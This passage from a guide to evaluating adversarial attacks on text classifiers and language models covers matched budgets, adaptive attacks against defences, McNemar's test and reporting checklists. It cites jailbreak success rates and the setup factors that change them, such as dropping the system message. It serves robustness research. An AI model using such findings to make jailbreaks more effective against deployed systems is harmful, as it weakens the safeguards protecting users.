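A claim that one attack or search method is better than another requires testing both with the same model, inputs, search space and budget. If the claim is only that one complete attack works better for a spammer, the two attacks may draw their edits from different sources, but their final texts must satisfy the same rules and pass the same label check.

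Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or the same success rate. Suppose attack A succeeds on 60% of texts with 100 queries per text, and attack B on 70% with 1,000. These results don't show which attack is better. The tester can run both with 100 queries per text and compare success rates, or count how many queries each needs to reach 60%. Unmatched results can rank two attacks only if one is better on every measure, for example if it has a higher success rate, uses fewer queries and makes smaller edits.

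Attacks that make the same number of queries can still differ in total effort. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attack may also call helper models or compute gradients, and recommend counting these separately.

### Claims about models

To show that one model is more robust than another, a tester needs attacks that are equally strong against each. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote the best-known guidance on this, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, mainly for image classifiers. They warn against results such as "A is more robust against attack X, and B against attack Y", which are useless if X is strong and Y is weak. Instead, the tester should run every attack on every model and count a text as broken if any attack succeeds on it.

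Counting the texts that at least one attack breaks can give a considerably different result from counting each attack's successes separately. If two attacks each succeed on 35% of the texts, together they may break anywhere from 35% to 70% of them. A table that lists only the two separate rates doesn't show the combined rate.

The models should also be compared on the same texts. Two models with different clean accuracies label different texts correctly, and the weaker model may get mostly the easy ones right. Comparing attack success rates on the texts both models labelled correctly removes this difference. After-attack accuracy on the whole shared sample is an alternative, but it also reflects clean accuracy.

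A low success rate may mean only that the attack isn't working. Carlini and colleagues suggest several checks:

- Doubling the number of search steps should not raise the success rate much.
- Allowing larger edits should never lower it.
- With no limit on the edits, the attack should succeed every time.

Running an attack without constraints can test the setup if the classifier recognises both classes. With no constraints and no check that the true label stays the same, an attacker can replace a positive review with a negative one, and a working sentiment classifier will change its label. If the attack still fails, something is wrong with the attack or the classifier. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) says that such tests don't carry over directly to language models in general, because even unrestricted automatic attacks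 often fail to break them.

### Claims about defences

Testing a defence requires attacks adapted to it. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and consider tests with unadapted attacks to be of very limited use. Existing attacks were developed against older models, so with their default settings they may fail against a new defence for reasons an attacker could easily correct.

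Suppose a spam filter has a spelling corrector in front of it. If the tester writes misspelt messages to fool the filter alone and then sends them through the corrector, the result shows only that the corrector repairs those messages. An adaptive test queries the corrector and filter together, so it can find edits that the corrector misses. The tester should also run the attack on the filter alone to confirm that the attack works without the defence.

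*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) applied this approach to thirteen published defences. For each one, the researchers read the paper and source code, looked for reasons the defence might fail, and based an attack on them. They were testing whether the original evaluations were adequate, and explicitly left open whether the underlying ideas have merit.

An adversarially trained classifier should also be tested on kinds of edit that were not part of its training. Tamber and colleagues found that training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others, while a combination of methods did better. The attack's search budget should also be large, because a small one can make a defence look better than it is.

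Finally, a defence can lower the attack success rate by making the classifier less useful. Beyer and colleagues want every evaluation of a language model defence to include how often the model refuses harmless requests. The equivalents for classifiers are clean accuracy and, if the defence rejects suspicious texts, the share of ordinary texts it rejects.

### Testing a difference on shared inputs

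When two attacks run on the same texts, the texts on which both succeed or both fail reveal nothing about which is better. McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the standard way to compare two classifiers on shared data, uses only the rest. Let *b* be the number of texts on which only attack A succeeds and *c* the number on which only attack B does. If the attacks were equally good, each of these texts would be like a coin toss, and *b* − *c* would typically differ from zero by about √(*b* + *c*). The test statistic is therefore:

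*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. The table shows two invented tests on 1,000 texts, with the same success rates in both.

| | Mostly the same texts | Often different texts |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks succeed | 300 | 200 |
| Only A succeeds | 60 | 160 |
| Only B succeeds | 40 | 140 |
| Neither succeeds | 600 | 500 |
| Success rates of A and B | 36% and 34% | 36% and 34% |
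| *z* | 20/√100 = 2.0 | 20/√300 ≈ 1.15 |
| 95% interval for the gap, in points | 0.0 to 4.0 | −1.4 to 5.4 |
| Texts broken by at least one attack | 40% | 50% |

A two-point gap is barely significant in one test and far from significant in the other. A reader who sees only the two success rates can't tell which case applies, and a test that ignores the pairing would give a *z* of about 0.94 for both. Papers should therefore publish *b* and *c* or, better, the outcome for every text.

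Even the *z* of 2.0 is weak evidence. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends a common correction for whole-number counts, which subtracts 1 from the size of the difference and lowers *z* to 1.9, just short of significance. If the true gap is two points and the attacks disagree on 10% of texts, a test with 1,000 texts will detect the gap only about half the time. Card and colleagues use an 80% chance of detection as the minimum, which would take about 2,000 texts here, or about 5,900 if the attacks disagree on 30%.

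The evidence is weaker still when the test texts are related. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than single versions when a question has several versions. A tester using rumours about a few events would likewise resample whole events.

McNemar's test also treats each outcome as fixed, although another run might produce a different one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates variation due to the choice of questions from variation in a model's answers to the same question. On a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can detect between two typical models is about 11 percentage points. Pairing reduces this to 8, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

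The same approach works for attacks that make random choices. The tester runs each attack several times, averages its success on each text, and tests whether the mean per-text difference between the attacks is zero. It also helps to compare two runs of the same attack, because their results can differ by several points, as those of Dynamic Deceptor on toxic comments apparently did.

### Changing one factor or crossing several

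The simplest way to find out why two results differ is to start from a reference set-up and change one factor at a time. Beyer and colleagues did this for a jailbreak attack on Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, the chat template is the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins, and the system message is a standing instruction to the model.

| Change from the reference set-up | Success rate |
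|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Chat template from another source | 85% |
| Different filter for the attack's symbols | 78% |
| Symbols outside the basic English set allowed | 73% |
| Model's numbers stored at lower precision | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

Each row can be compared with the reference, but any two of the other rows usually differ from each other in two ways. Beyer and colleagues write that lower precision reduced the success rate by 14%, which matches the gap between 85% and 71%, but those runs also used different templates. The effect of precision alone is the gap between 77% and 71%, or six points.

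Nguyen and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which changing the budgets reversed the ranking of two jailbreak methods. On one model, the first method led the second 64% to 32% before the change and trailed it 16% to 66% afterwards. The change gave the second method five answers per request instead of one. It also cut the first method from five separate searches, each of up to five rounds, to a single search, which reduced both the number of starting points and the number of answers. Nguyen and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of these changes. An extra run of the first method with five searches of one round each would have helped, because it has the same five-answer limit as the single search but keeps all five starting points.

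Changing one factor at a time fails when the effect of one factor depends on another. In the experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, temperature hardly mattered on the larger model with one answer per request, but it had a large effect with 49. They discovered this because they crossed the factors, measuring every combination of sampling setting and number of answers.

The number of runs in a full crossing grows quickly. Five factors with two levels each need 32 runs, compared with 6 for changing one factor at a time. With three levels each, the numbers are 243 and 11. Every run in the full crossing helps estimate the effect of every factor. But measuring how much one factor's effect depends on another factor takes about twice as many texts per run as measuring one factor's effect in a single setting with the same precision.

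It is usually best to cross only the two or three factors likely to affect each other and hold the rest fixed. Examples include the defence and the search budget, a prompted model and its task prompt, and the model and the task, which is the pair crossed in the runs proposed for PromptAttack. If an attack takes days to run and the claim concerns a single setting, a one-factor design is enough.

### Curves instead of single rates

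A paper can avoid much of the argument about query budgets and similarity thresholds by reporting the success rate over a range of both. Let *S*(*q*, *t*) be the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds, within *q* queries, an accepted edit with a similarity of at least *t*. The best achievable rate cannot fall as *q* increases or rise as *t* increases, so a measured curve that does either points to a fault in the attack or to chance.

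The similarity curve usually takes more work than the query curve, because most attacks stop at their first success. Deleting the edits that fall below a stricter threshold gives a success rate that is too low, since a search run with that threshold might have found a better edit. The tester therefore has to rerun the attack at each threshold, unless the attack already searches for the smallest successful edit on each text.

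If one attack's curve lies above the other's across the tested range, the claim that it is better holds for that range. If the curves cross, as those of PWWS and Maheshwary and colleagues' method do on long film reviews, the paper should report where. Curves also correct mistaken beliefs about how much computation an attack needs. Beyer and colleagues found that one jailbreak attack thought to be slow could reach substantial success rates with far fewer steps than its default.

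### What to report

Recent guidance on jailbreak tests largely agrees on what a paper has to record. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes the success rate as a random quantity that depends on the judge's temperature, the threshold for success, the number of answers and the attack's random seed, and says that most published results fix none of these. Papers that test hosted models also have to record the test date. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that one attack's success rate on GPT models fell to about 5% after its prompts became public, probably because of safety updates. Running an open model through a hosting service instead of locally changed success rates by at most 1 to 3 percentage points.

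For a text classifier, another researcher needs at least the following to reproduce a success rate:

- **Model:** the exact version or saved weights, the date of the test, the task prompt, the sampling settings, the numerical precision, and whether the model ran locally or on a hosted service.
- **Inputs:** the texts or their identifiers, how the tester chose them, the classes attacked, the clean accuracy, and the denominator of the success rate.
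- **Attack:** the code version, permitted edits, constraints with their thresholds, search method, random seeds, and any tuning.
- **Budget:** the maximum number of queries and tries per input, the stopping rule, and the calls to helper models.
- **Label check:** who or what checked the labels, the instructions, and the error rate for each attack and model.
- **Results:** the edited texts, the outcome and number of queries for every input, including failures, and the variation between complete runs.
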